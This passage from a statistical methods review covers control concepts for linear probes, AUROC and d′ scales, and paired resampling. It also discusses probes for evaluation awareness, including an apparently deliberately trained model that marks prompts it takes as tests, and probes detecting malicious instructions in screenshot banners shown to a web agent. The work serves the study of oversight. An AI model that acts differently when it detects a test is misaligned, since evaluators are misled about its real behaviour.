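where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Counting errors also favours layer 20. Moving from the control to the target reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 7 to 3 percent at layer 10, and from 1 to 0.1 percent at layer 20.

AUROC compresses differences near its maximum, so incidental cues can hide a real concept. Suppose that courtesy and an incidental cue lie along independent directions, and the probe weights them optimally. Their squared d′ values then add:

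d′² = d′²(concept) + d′²(incidental).

In the next table, courtesy alone would give a d′ of 1.5. The control arm has the same incidental cue as the target arm, and for simplicity we assume that the control concept contributes nothing to d′.

| Incidental d′ | Target AUROC | Control AUROC | Excess in AUROC | Excess in d′ | Excess in d′² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.856 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
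| 2 | 0.961 | 0.921 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.9987 | 0.9977 | 0.001 | 0.27 | 2.25 |

The concept is equally strong in every row, but the excess in AUROC falls from 0.356 to 0.001. Only the squared scale recovers the same value each time. This result depends on independence and optimal weighting, which real probes satisfy only roughly. Difference-in-differences also depends on the scale, because if ridership in two towns changes by the same number of passengers, it usually won't change by the same percentage.

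Converting AUROC to d′ doesn't add precision, and near the ceiling a few pairs can change d′ substantially. With 200 prompts in each set, there are 40,000 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.999 means that 40 are in the wrong order. Correcting 20 of them would raise d′ by 0.28, whereas correcting 20 pairs at an AUROC of 0.97 would raise it by only 0.01. A perfect AUROC gives an infinite d′. When the target and control are both close to the ceiling, it is better to make the task harder, for instance by training on fewer frames or using subtler endings.

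### An arithmetic control that failed at the ceiling

Shalev Merin had to change measures for this reason. The study tested whether a model computes an intermediate result that it never writes down. In one set of word problems, a child starts with a stickers, receives b more and then uses c of them. In a twin set, someone takes b of the stickers away instead. The model might compute a + b in the original problem and a − b in its twin, so each value can serve as the control for the other.

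The first version of the comparison used probe accuracies, and it failed on a case with a known answer. Qwen2.5-7B was one token away from writing the sum or difference of two digits, which it usually got right, but probe accuracy was only 0.017 higher for the needed value than for its control. Probes could read both values almost perfectly, and they could also read four random functions of the two digits with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00.

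The replacement measures how much of the variance in the activations each value explains, after regression has removed the part that depends on each input separately. D₊ is the share explained by a + b minus the share explained by a − b, in problems that need addition. D₋ is the reverse, in problems that need subtraction. The score is their average:

I = (D₊ + D₋)/2.

Averaging D₊ and D₋ cancels any fixed advantage of sums over differences, or the reverse. Suppose sums explain 3 points more variance than differences because of how the model encodes numbers, and being needed adds 2 points to either one. D₊ is then 5 and D₋ is −1, so their average is 2, which is the effect of being needed.

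Shalev Merin set the threshold using 420 simulated datasets that mixed the inputs but contained no intermediate result. The highest ratio of the score to the share explained by the needed value was 0.19 in these simulations, and Merin required a ratio of at least 0.30. The new measure passed two further tests with known answers, with ratios of 0.65 and 0.48.

The comparison also gave a positive result for the sticker problems in Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times. In addition problems, a + b explained 0.6 percent of the remaining variance and a − b explained 0.4 percent. In subtraction problems, the figures were 0.1 and 0.8 percent. The ratio was 0.63, but the signal is very small. The result also can't show that the model computed a + b first, because adding c back to the final answer gives the same last digit as a + b.

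### Choosing the control concept

A control that is too easy, too hard or related to the target biases the excess. The numbers in the table below are again illustrative. The target has an AUROC of 0.96 and a d′² of 6.25, of which courtesy contributes 2.25. The unrelated control concepts contribute nothing of their own.

| Control | Control d′² | Control AUROC | Excess in AUROC | Excess in d′² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
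| Well matched | 4 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 2.25 |
| Too easy | 9 | 0.98 | −0.02 | −2.75 |
| Too hard | 1 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 5.25 |
| Related to courtesy | 5 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 1.25 |

The time-of-day control might be too easy if its endings repeat the same few words, and too hard if they only hint at the time of day. A contrast between cheerful and gloomy endings would be a poor control for courtesy, because rude remarks also sound unpleasant. Its score would include some of the courtesy signal, so subtracting that score would remove real evidence.

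*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) describes this last problem in a different field. Researchers compared authors flagged as users of language models with authors given placebo flags. But productive authors were more likely to receive either kind of flag, so the placebo group contained 1.3 to 1.5 times as many flagged users as it should have. Any real effect would therefore partly appear in the placebo group too. The paper concludes that an effect can be real even when the placebo result matches it.

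The researcher can check whether a control is related to the target by applying the courtesy probe to the time-of-day prompts. If the two are unrelated, the AUROC should be close to 0.5. Mueller and colleagues ran this kind of test on their four concepts and found that each probe did well on its own concept but was at chance on the others. An AUROC well below 0.5 would also be a warning, because it would mean the concepts are related with the labels reversed.

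Li and colleagues show how much the result can depend on the control. They studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read screenshots, on web tasks, and used a probe to detect malicious instructions in a banner pasted onto the screen. They then changed the banner's content and scored the new screens with the same probe.

| Banner | AUROC against clean screens | Excess of malicious banner | AUROC, malicious against this banner |
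|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | | |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.005 | 0.718 |
| Blank rectangle | 0.691 | 0.307 | 0.990 |
| Loosely matched harmless text | 0.537 | 0.461 | |

The loosely matched banner differed from the malicious one in colour, length and style. A comparison with that banner alone would have suggested that the probe detected malicious content. The excess disappeared when the control was a gibberish banner with the same layout and number of characters as the malicious one.

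The harmless instruction is harder to interpret because its excess is only 0.005, yet the probe scored the malicious banner higher on 18 of 20 matched screens. Comparing the two banners directly avoids the ceiling, because the probe no longer has to separate either one from a clean screen. This comparison gives an AUROC of 0.718, so the probe may be somewhat sensitive to meaning, although the harmless banners used only five different texts.

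Li and colleagues did not retrain the probe for each control, as a full contrast arm would require. A probe trained to detect blank rectangles would probably score much higher than 0.691, because a coloured rectangle is easy to pick out. Reusing the target's probe tests what that probe responds to, whereas retraining tests how easily the pipeline can separate each pair of sets. If the question is whether the target is unusually separable, the excess should be calculated from retrained probes.

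Using several controls makes it less likely that one unlucky choice decides the result. Different controls can also rule out different explanations, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did with two controls for position in a reasoning chain. If the target concept is courtesy, the researcher might add controls for indoor against outdoor settings and one person against several. She should choose all the controls before seeing any scores and report the target's excess over each one, because picking the weakest control afterwards would make almost any target look special.

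### An interval for the excess

The two arms share their frames, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If a frame produces unusual activations, it may lower both AUROCs. The variance of the excess is

Var(E) = Var(S_target) + Var(S_control) − 2 Cov(S_target, S_control),

so a positive covariance makes the estimate more precise. Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 0.03 and their correlation is 0.7. The standard error of the difference is then 0.023. Treating the arms as independent would give 0.042, and an excess of 0.06 would fall from 2.6 standard errors to 1.4.

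Paired resampling takes account of the correlation automatically. With five test folds of four frames, the researcher repeats these steps perhaps 2,000 times:

1. Draw four frames with replacement from each fold.
2. Take the held-out scores for those frames from both arms, including repeats.
3. Calculate each arm's AUROC within each fold and average over the folds, because probes from different folds may score on different scales.
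4. Convert the averages to d′ if she is using that scale, and subtract.

The middle 95 percent of the results is her interval. Drawing separate frames for each arm would discard the pairing.

Pairing can greatly change the size of a measured effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared the effects of two training datasets on the same test items. It found a difference of 0.502 standard deviations when it paired the two readings for each item, but 0.080 when it treated them as independent samples. The items varied widely in topic, difficulty and text length, and pairing removed the influence of that variation.

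The estimated uncertainty in the excess depends on what is resampled. For the memorisation probes on GPT-2 Medium, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* placed neutral passages before each text and resampled those passages, which gave an interval of 0.184 to 0.203 for the excess. Leaving out one source text at a time gave values from 0.095 to 0.250. This second range is not a confidence interval, but it shows that the result depends far more on the seven source texts than on the neutral passages.

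Even a correct interval over frames leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of control concept. Measuring that uncertainty requires a set of control concepts. *Learning to Read Out* does this for categories of words. It replaces each category with random tokens of similar frequency, length and type, trains the same probe on them, and repeats this 20 times. If the real category scores higher than all 20 replacements, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With only three control concepts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4.

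## Probes for evaluation awareness under 36 prompt pairs

A probe's score also depends on the prompts that define the target concept, and researchers often use only one set. An example is evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor predictor of its behaviour in ordinary use.

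### From prompts to a score

At each layer ℓ, a researcher builds a difference-of-means probe w_ℓ from prompts that describe a test and prompts that describe ordinary use. She then projects the activations of a separate set of texts onto w_ℓ and calculates how well the projections separate test texts from ordinary ones. Taking the best layer gives one number per model,

S = max_ℓ |AUROC_ℓ − 0.5|.

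Because S uses an absolute value, separating the classes in reverse order counts as much as separating them in the expected order. An S of 0.2 can come from an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that S rises with model size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They excluded the Qwen models, whose scores did not follow the trend, citing reports that benchmark questions had leaked into Qwen's training data. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen and found no steady rise. In Gemma 2, the best layer's AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion to 0.792 at 3 billion, then dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion.

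### One concept, 36 directions

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Valentin Noël (2026) tested how much such results depend on wording. Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, and paired them in all 36 ways around identical task text, so each model's 36 directions differ only because of the descriptions. The main results come from Qwen2.5 at four sizes, scored on the same 400 texts that the two earlier studies used.

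The table shows S for three of the pairs. All three use the same description of a test, in which human supervisors watch the session for misconduct.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind an app's API | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
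| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using only the first pair would report that larger models are more aware of tests, and one using only the third would report the opposite. The third pair's negative trend comes almost entirely from the smallest model, since the other three score within 0.002 of each other. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

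Correlations based on four models are usually unreliable, so Noël split the scoring texts in half 20 times and estimated each pair's slope on both halves. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.874 for the full set, so the trends are not due to the choice of texts. But both halves used the same four models, so this test can't show whether any of the trends would hold for a fifth.

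The range was similarly wide in two other families. With six sizes of Qwen3, the correlations ran from −0.62 to +0.999, and 67 percent were positive. With four sizes of OLMo-2, they ran from −0.84 to +0.995, and 83 percent were positive. A single prompt pair would therefore usually give a rising trend in these families, but it would give a falling one about a third of the time with Qwen3 and a sixth of the time with OLMo-2.

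Noël also attributes the disagreement between the two published studies to prompt choice, which is doubtful because both appear to have built their directions from the same 203 questions. The studies tested different models, which may be enough to explain the different trends. Data handling could also explain them, because Noël found that two of the released score files store layers and texts in the opposite order from the others, and that the sign of the published trend depends on which order the authors intended.

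### How similar the directions are

Noël compared directions in ten models from four families. Two directions built from the same pair of descriptions, each using a different half of the task texts, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs averaged 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees.

The similarity of 0.9995 is partly a result of the design. If an activation is roughly the sum of a part for the description and a part for the task, the task part cancels when both prompts in a pair contain the same task text. The direction from a single task text had a similarity of 0.9925 to the full direction. On Manek's contrastive questions, which vary in wording, the directions from two halves had a similarity of 0.931, and a single question gave only 0.138.

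The average of 0.3749 includes pairs that have one description in common. Noël attributes 27.3 percent of the variance in the directions to a part that all pairs share, 39.9 percent to the description of the test and 31.5 percent to the description of ordinary use. If these parts are at right angles, two pairs with no description in common have a similarity of about 0.27. Sharing the test description raises it to 0.67, and sharing the other one raises it to 0.59. Each pair shares its test description with five others, its description of ordinary use with another five, and neither with the remaining 25. The expected average is therefore

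(25 × 0.273 + 5 × 0.672 + 5 × 0.588)/35 = 0.375,

which matches the measured value. Two researchers who write their prompts independently should expect a similarity closer to 0.27.

This is still far above chance, since random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. The 36 directions therefore share something, which could be the idea of a test or another difference that runs through all the descriptions, such as a more formal tone in those about tests.

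### Why more prompts help and more texts do not

To find out why the scores differed, Noël used generalizability theory, a statistical method for measurements whose results depend on how they are made. It divides the variance of the scores among the model, the prompt pair, the sample of scoring texts and the interactions between them. In the four Qwen2.5 models, only 0.8 percent of the variance came from differences between the models.

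The main problem in comparing models is that their ranking depends on the prompt pair, an interaction between model and prompt. In the table above, the 3B model beats the 7B model by 0.117 with the API description but loses to it by 0.028 with the agent description. Scoring more texts would make each number more precise but would not remove the reversal. Averaging over many prompt pairs would help, because a model's advantage under one pair tends to cancel its disadvantage under another.

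For k prompt pairs and n blocks of scoring texts, the reliability of a comparison between models is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mp/k + σ²_mt/n + σ²_r/(kn)).

Here σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mp and σ²_mt are the variances from the interactions of model with prompt pair and model with text, and σ²_r is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 means all the observed differences between models are stable. If σ²_m = 1, σ²_mp = 13, σ²_mt = 1 and σ²_r = 0, the reliability with one prompt pair and one block of texts is 1/15, or 0.07. Increasing the number of text blocks to 100 leaves it at 0.07, but increasing the number of prompt pairs to 100 instead raises it to 0.47.

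In Noël's data, σ²_mp was 13.4 times as large as σ²_mt. The reliability with one prompt pair and one block of texts was 0.018. Unlimited texts could raise it to only 0.021, but unlimited prompt pairs could raise it to 0.541. Reaching the conventional standard of 0.80 would take about nine pairs if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. With the smaller differences Noël measured, adding pairs alone would never reach that standard.

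The 36 prompt pairs are also not independent, because they are combinations of 12 descriptions. Two pairs that share a description also share whatever advantage it gives to a particular model. Treating the pairs as independent raises the estimated reliability of the full design from 0.257 to 0.629.

The 0.8 percent is uncertain because it comes from four models in one family. The model's share was 3.2 percent in Qwen3 and 13.1 percent in OLMo-2. A small share could also mean that the models are about equally aware of tests, in which case even a perfect measurement would show little difference between them. But the interaction would still make a ranking based on one prompt pair misleading.

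Noël also wrote 12 versions of the data-processing procedure, all consistent with the published description. They differed in details such as which layers to include, whether to drop blank tokens and how to encode line breaks. The choice of version accounted for 27.5 percent of the total variance, more than any other single component.

### What a direction without content can score

S can be well above zero even for a direction that has nothing to do with tests. In the scoring set, the test texts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real requests from users, so the classes differ in many ways at once. Let δ be the difference between the two classes' average activations and Σ the covariance within a class. For a random unit direction u in d dimensions,

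E[(u·δ)²] = ‖δ‖²/d and E[uᵀΣu] = tr(Σ)/d.

The squared signal-to-noise ratio along u is therefore about ‖δ‖²/tr(Σ), and the number of dimensions cancels out. If the classes lie far apart relative to their total spread, a typical random direction will partly separate them, though either class may score higher. Noël calculated that such a direction should have an AUROC of about 0.570 at a single layer, ignoring which class scores higher, and measured 0.599.

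Choosing the best layer raises the score further. Suppose a random direction's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.12 at each layer. Its median distance from 0.5 is 0.08 at one layer, but 0.22 at the best of ten independent layers. Real layers are not independent, because each one builds on the previous layer's activations. A fair control should choose its best layer from about as many effectively independent layers as the real direction does.

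Noël used two controls. The first permutes the labels, much as a control task does for a trained probe. The released version of Manek's probe reads each question twice, once with each answer letter, and averages the differences aᵢ − bᵢ between the two activations. The control flips the sign of each difference at random:

w = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), with sᵢ = +1 or −1.

This keeps the prompts, the averaging and the choice of layer, and removes only the link between the labels and the direction.

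The second control is a random direction that changes gradually from layer to layer. In its standard form, each layer's direction is 0.89 times the previous layer's plus 0.46 times new random noise. The 0.89 matches the similarity between real directions in adjacent layers. But real directions also stay similar across more distant layers, whereas the control's similarity falls to 0.89¹⁰, or 0.31, after ten layers. The control therefore amounts to more effectively independent attempts to separate the labels, which tends to set a higher floor. For this reason, Noël relies mainly on the permuted labels.

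Manek's score for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.190, was below the floor from permuted labels. The released code contains two prompt formats, with no record of which one produced the published results, and the floor was 0.220 with one and 0.203 with the other. For the 0.5B model, the published score of 0.211 was 2.07 standard deviations above the floor with one format and 0.18 with the other. Three of the four Qwen models scored at least two standard deviations above the floor with one of the formats, but none did so with both.

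Noël then added a second concept, refusal of harmful requests, which gave 11 combinations of model and concept. Only three exceeded their floor by two standard deviations. But the median excess was 1.8 standard deviations, whereas directions with no relevant information should have had a median near zero. Many of the others probably fell just short, and the 11 results together suggest the directions do carry some signal. For refusal, the AUROC was also close to 1.0, which left little room for an excess.

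The same check had less effect on the result from Chaudhary and colleagues. Subtracting a floor for the choice of layer lowered the correlation between S and model size only from 0.600 to 0.561, because the floor hardly changed with size. Noël could not run the permuted-label control on those models because it would have required new activations from models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Manek also reported that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow. In Qwen 2.5, the best layer was in the last 4 percent of the network at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and in the first 4 percent at 14 and 32 billion. When Noël resampled the data, the best layer moved across 26 percent of the network in the median model and up to 83 percent in one. The shift may be real, but the position of the best layer is weak evidence for it because probe performance varies little across layers.

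### Random directions that average 0.5

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reached a more positive conclusion. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, with wording such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" in one version and "You are talking to a real user" in the other. They used it to separate 100 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, from 100 in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters.

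As a control, they drew directions uniformly at random and found an average AUROC close to 0.5 at every layer. They concluded that the separation was specific to evaluation awareness.

This is compatible with Noël's finding that random directions score well above chance, because Heidari and colleagues did not take the absolute distance from 0.5. If a direction u has an AUROC of A, the opposite direction −u has an AUROC of 1 − A, and a random draw is equally likely to produce either. The average AUROC over random directions is therefore 0.5, however different the two classes are. For example, AUROCs of 0.3 and 0.7 average 0.5, even though each would give an S of 0.2.

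The variation between random directions is more informative than their average. Heidari and colleagues report narrow bands around 0.5 across ten seeds, which would mean that a typical random direction separates the classes poorly. But their rule for generating the directions allows several per seed, and averaging those would narrow the bands even if individual directions varied widely. The comparison also favours the probe, because the probe's headline score comes from its best layer, while the control is scored at each layer separately.

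The control makes a general error in the pipeline unlikely, such as one that favours the correct class whatever the direction, but it can't show which difference between MASK and WildChat the probe detects. Every test prompt comes from MASK and every ordinary prompt from WildChat, so the label and the source overlap completely. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the two datasets also differ in topic, style and length.

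Their main defence is that the 16 pairs match in style and content, so the direction is unlikely to represent surface features of the datasets. This is an advantage over a probe trained on MASK and WildChat. But Noël also held the task text fixed, and the directions still depended heavily on the descriptions around it. For instance, a direction from "evaluator" to "user" could partly represent assigned roles, and many MASK prompts assign the model a role.

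One result from Nemotron, the largest of the six models, is hard to reconcile with a general direction for tests. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all tokens, the direction's AUROC on MASK was about 0.3 in the middle layers, which means it ranked test prompts and WildChat prompts in the opposite order from two other benchmarks. If the direction represented being tested, prompts from all three benchmarks should fall on the same side of WildChat.

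Devbunova found another inconsistency, which was that probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B classified none of the prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as tests. This was true even of the probe trained on every combination of source and format.

To test whether the direction's content matters, a researcher could keep the 16 tasks and replace "AI evaluator" and "real user" with two roles unrelated to evaluation, such as a dentist and a plumber. She would score the new direction on the same MASK and WildChat prompts and choose its best layer in the same way. If it also reached 0.7, the original result would be weak evidence that the original direction tracks evaluation. She would need several such controls and several wordings of the evaluation contrast.

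### What each study can claim

Noël's conclusion is only about the estimator and makes no claim about whether models represent being tested. The evidence for it is strong because changing the prompt pair changed the ranking of the same models on the same texts. The conclusion would hold even if the 36 descriptions were not typical of what researchers would write, though the exact share of variance could change.

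Heidari and colleagues mainly ask whether a model has any internal distinction between tests and ordinary use, which doesn't require ranking models. Their best evidence comes from steering, which meant adding the direction to the model's activations while it wrote. They rated each response from 0 to 3 for how strongly it showed awareness of a test. In three of the four models they steered, pushing towards the evaluation side raised the average rating, by about 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points. In the fourth, Qwen3-32B, the effect was irregular across layers and many outputs were empty. The direction therefore affects evaluation-related behaviour in three models, at least when the activations are changed artificially.

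Comparing prompts within one benchmark avoids the difference in source. Heidari and colleagues tested whether the probe's score on 1,000 MASK prompts predicted how strongly the unsteered responses showed awareness of a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them it was no higher than the best result from random directions. But at least 93.9 percent of the responses were rated zero for awareness, so the probe had little variation to predict.

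In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created a label that varies more. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test. They used the same 16 prompt pairs to build a direction from the original model, and tested whether that direction could predict the symbol before the trained model started to reason.

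| Dataset | AUROC for predicting § | § rate without steering | Steered towards test | Steered towards ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 4.8% | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| BBH | 0.931 | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% |

The median AUROC was 0.485. The one high score, on a set of reasoning problems called BBH, occurred because prompts there begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

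Steering along the same direction nevertheless changed the behaviour on all four datasets. On three of them, steering one way raised the rate of the symbol and steering the other way lowered it. General damage to the model would not easily explain this. A direction can therefore influence how a model responds to a possible test without showing which prompts the model classifies as tests. Donnelly and colleagues studied only one trained model, and its symbol mostly tracked cues such as multiple-choice options. The symbol appeared on 99.7 percent of questions from the exam benchmark MMLU but on only 5.0 percent of harmful requests from HarmBench, so it is an incomplete label for evaluation awareness.

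## Benchmark contamination: an excess measure tested where nothing was there

A benchmark score is misleading if the questions were in the model's training data, because part of the score then reflects memory instead of ability. Researchers call this benchmark contamination. Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't search it for the questions. But if training on a text leaves a trace in the activations, a linear probe might separate benchmark items from similar items the model has never seen.

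Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, fine-tuned a copy of the target model on a set of documents, trained a logistic probe on the copy's activations to recognise those documents, and applied the probe to the original model to detect its pre-training data. On WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia extracts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.698 for Pythia-2.8B, against 0.655 for the best earlier method. *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (2025) used the activations of individual neurons for the same purpose.

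The probe did much worse on models that researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. Its AUROC was 0.540 for one benchmark, whose questions appeared once in the training data, and 0.519 for another, whose questions appeared twice. One likely reason for the difference is how WikiMIA's texts were chosen.

### Splits by date

WikiMIA's "seen" texts come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its "unseen" texts from pages about events after the start of 2023. A model trained between those dates can't have had the second set in its training data. But the two sets also describe different events, so a classifier can separate them without access to the model.

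Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built classifiers that predict whether a text was in a model's training data without using the model. The simplest one finds the latest date in each text and labels the text "seen" if that date is before 2023. It identified 52.3 percent of the seen texts while mislabeling 5 percent of the unseen ones. A classifier based on word counts identified 94.7 percent at the same error rate. The best published method with access to a model identified 43.2 percent.

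They found the same problem in all eight datasets they examined, including some whose creators had tried to remove it. One dataset used only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg had added the unseen books to its site later than the seen ones. By then it had changed details of its standard preface, such as the ending of a web link from ".htm" to ".html". A classifier that looked for such details caught 55.1 percent of the seen books while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the unseen ones. At the same error rate, the best published method caught 18.8 percent. Even in a dataset that compared research papers from February and March 2023, the March papers were about 25 times more likely to mention GPT-4, which came out that month.

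The published methods may still detect something about training data. The word-count classifier learned from labelled examples in the same dataset, whereas several of the methods it beat compute one fixed statistic. But a high score on these datasets is not evidence of memory, because the difference between the texts is enough to produce a high score. Das and colleagues recommend testing on models whose developers split the data at random before training.

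### A baseline built from surface features

*Excess Separability*, Florian Braun's August 2026 preprint, tries to measure how much a probe gains from the model beyond what the text alone reveals. It compares a suspect set of benchmark items with a reference set of similar items that the model has not seen. If the model has seen neither set, someone who reads only the text should do no better than chance at telling them apart.

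Few benchmarks have a suitable reference set. The safest way to get one is to split the items at random before training and give the model only one half, but only the developer can do this. Another way is to commission new items that match the old ones. GSM1k, for example, was written to match GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A third is to compare training text with held-out text from the same collection.

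The probe reads the model's activations at the last token before the answer. Contamination raises a model's accuracy on the questions, so a probe that also read activations from the answer could separate the sets by detecting whether the model gives the answer a high probability. That separation would only reflect the difference in accuracy.

Braun also trains a ridge probe on features that owe nothing to the model's memory of the items:

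- the average of the prompt's token embeddings;
- frequencies of character sequences three to five characters long;
- simple statistics such as length and the share of digits;
- the probabilities that a different model assigns to the text.

With A_ℓ the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ and B the accuracy of this surface-feature baseline, the excess is

Δ_ℓ = A_ℓ − B.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) uses a text-only classifier differently, as a check before the audit. If the classifier can separate the seen texts from the unseen ones, the audit fails. Six of the paper's own comparisons failed because the two groups of texts came from different collections.

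### Why the size of the baseline matters

Braun first tested the excess on simulated activations with 12 layers of 96 dimensions and 200 suspect items. The suspect and reference sets differed in a surface property, but the simulation contained no memory of either. A test at the 0.05 level should therefore give a false positive in about 5 percent of simulations.

| Features in the baseline | Baseline accuracy | False positives, largest excess | False positives, average excess | False positives, contrast over layers |
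|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 400 | 0.609 | 0.530 | 0.640 | 0.000 |
| 1,200 | 0.570 | 0.988 | 0.975 | 0.025 |

The test based on the largest excess worked when the baseline had as many features as the activations had dimensions. When the baseline had 1,200 features, the test reported contamination almost every time. The true separation between the sets was the same in each row, but baselines with more features detected it less well.

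A formula in Dobriban and Wager (2015), *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, explains the decline. Suppose two equally common classes have a spread of 1 in every direction, and their means are a distance 2a apart. A difference-of-means probe trained on n examples in d dimensions has an accuracy of about

Φ(a² / √(a² + d/n)).

The numerator comes from the true direction between the classes, and the d/n term comes from errors in estimating that direction. Each coordinate of the estimate has an error with variance 1/n, so d coordinates together add d/n to its squared length. These errors make new items' scores vary more without helping to separate the classes. Extra dimensions therefore lower accuracy if they add no separation, and extra training examples raise it.

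The formula fits the simulation well. If each probe trained on 320 of the 400 items in the comparison, setting a² to 0.304 gives the observed accuracy of 0.652 with 96 features. The formula then gives 0.596 with 400 features and 0.560 with 1,200, close to the measured 0.609 and 0.570. The match is only approximate because the baseline used ridge regression and the number of training items is assumed.

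If the probe reaches an accuracy of 0.65 on the activations and the baseline reaches only 0.57, the excess is 0.08 even though the model has memorized nothing. Shuffling the labels does not reveal this bias, because the probe and the baseline both fall to about 0.50 and their difference is close to zero whatever their dimensions.

In a real audit, the baseline would usually have far more features than the activations, because there are so many possible character sequences. The excess would then tend to be too high. With a baseline of a few simple statistics, the excess could instead be too low. If those statistics captured the whole surface difference, the baseline would be more accurate than an equally informative set of activations, and the excess could hide a real signal.

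### A contrast over layers

To remove the baseline from the test, Braun gives each layer a weight w_ℓ and makes the weights sum to zero. Because B is the same at every layer,

Σ w_ℓ(A_ℓ − B) = Σ w_ℓA_ℓ − B Σ w_ℓ = Σ w_ℓA_ℓ.

Suppose four layers have accuracies of 0.60, 0.62, 0.66 and 0.64, with weights of −3, −1, 1 and 3. The weighted sum is 0.16, and it stays 0.16 if we subtract a baseline of either 0.57 or 0.65 from every layer. In the simulation, the contrast had a false positive rate of at most 2.5 percent for all three baseline sizes.

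The contrast measures how accuracy changes with depth, not how high it is. This makes sense if the surface difference is readable in the embeddings, while memory becomes readable only after the model has processed the text. But the contrast can't detect a memory trace that is equally strong at every layer. It also assumes that the surface difference is equally easy to read at every layer, which may be false.

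### A placebo comparison

When Braun made the surface difference 25 percent easier to read in later layers, the contrast's false positive rate rose to 0.283, and at 50 percent it was 0.717. A second simulator behaved more like a residual stream, with noise building up from layer to layer. There, accuracy on uncontaminated data fell from 0.754 at the embedding layer to 0.657 at the last layer. The contrast became strongly negative, so it produced no false positives but could no longer detect a real signal.

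To correct for this, Braun runs the same probe on a placebo comparison. Both of its groups come from the reference set, so the model has seen neither. The researcher divides the items by some surface feature, such as length, and adjusts the division until the probe's accuracy at the embedding layer matches its accuracy on the main comparison. With P_ℓ the placebo accuracy at layer ℓ, the corrected contrast is

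T = Σ w_ℓ(A_ℓ − P_ℓ).

If a surface difference becomes easier to read with depth, it should raise A_ℓ and P_ℓ together. The correction lowered the false positive rate from 0.717 to 0.050. It also restored the test's power in the second simulator, where the test detected a planted signal of moderate size 78 percent of the time. Each rate comes from at most 60 simulated datasets, so the difference between 0.050 and the 0.083 seen in some other conditions could be chance.

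The placebo relies on an assumption similar to the contrast arm's. It assumes that probe accuracy changes with depth in the same way for two groups that differ in length as for the suspect and reference sets, which may instead differ in topic or style. Matching the two pairs on probe accuracy at the embedding layer makes this more plausible but can't guarantee it.

The placebo comparison also needs as many items as the main one. With half as many, the false positive rate in the first simulator was 0.217, compared with 0.067 at equal size. One might expect the contrast to cancel this error too, but a smaller sample does not lower accuracy by the same amount at every layer. Dobriban and Wager's formula shows why:

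| Layer | a² | Accuracy, 320 training items | Accuracy, 160 training items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.100 | 0.563 | 0.548 |
| Late | 0.304 | 0.652 | 0.625 |

Accuracy rises by about 9 points between the layers in the full-sized comparison but by about 8 in the half-sized one. Subtracting the half-sized placebo therefore leaves a rise of about one point, which looks like a signal. This did not happen with the second simulator, so the effect depends on the data. Braun avoids it by requiring a reference set twice as large as the suspect set.

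### Refitting the probe for every shuffle

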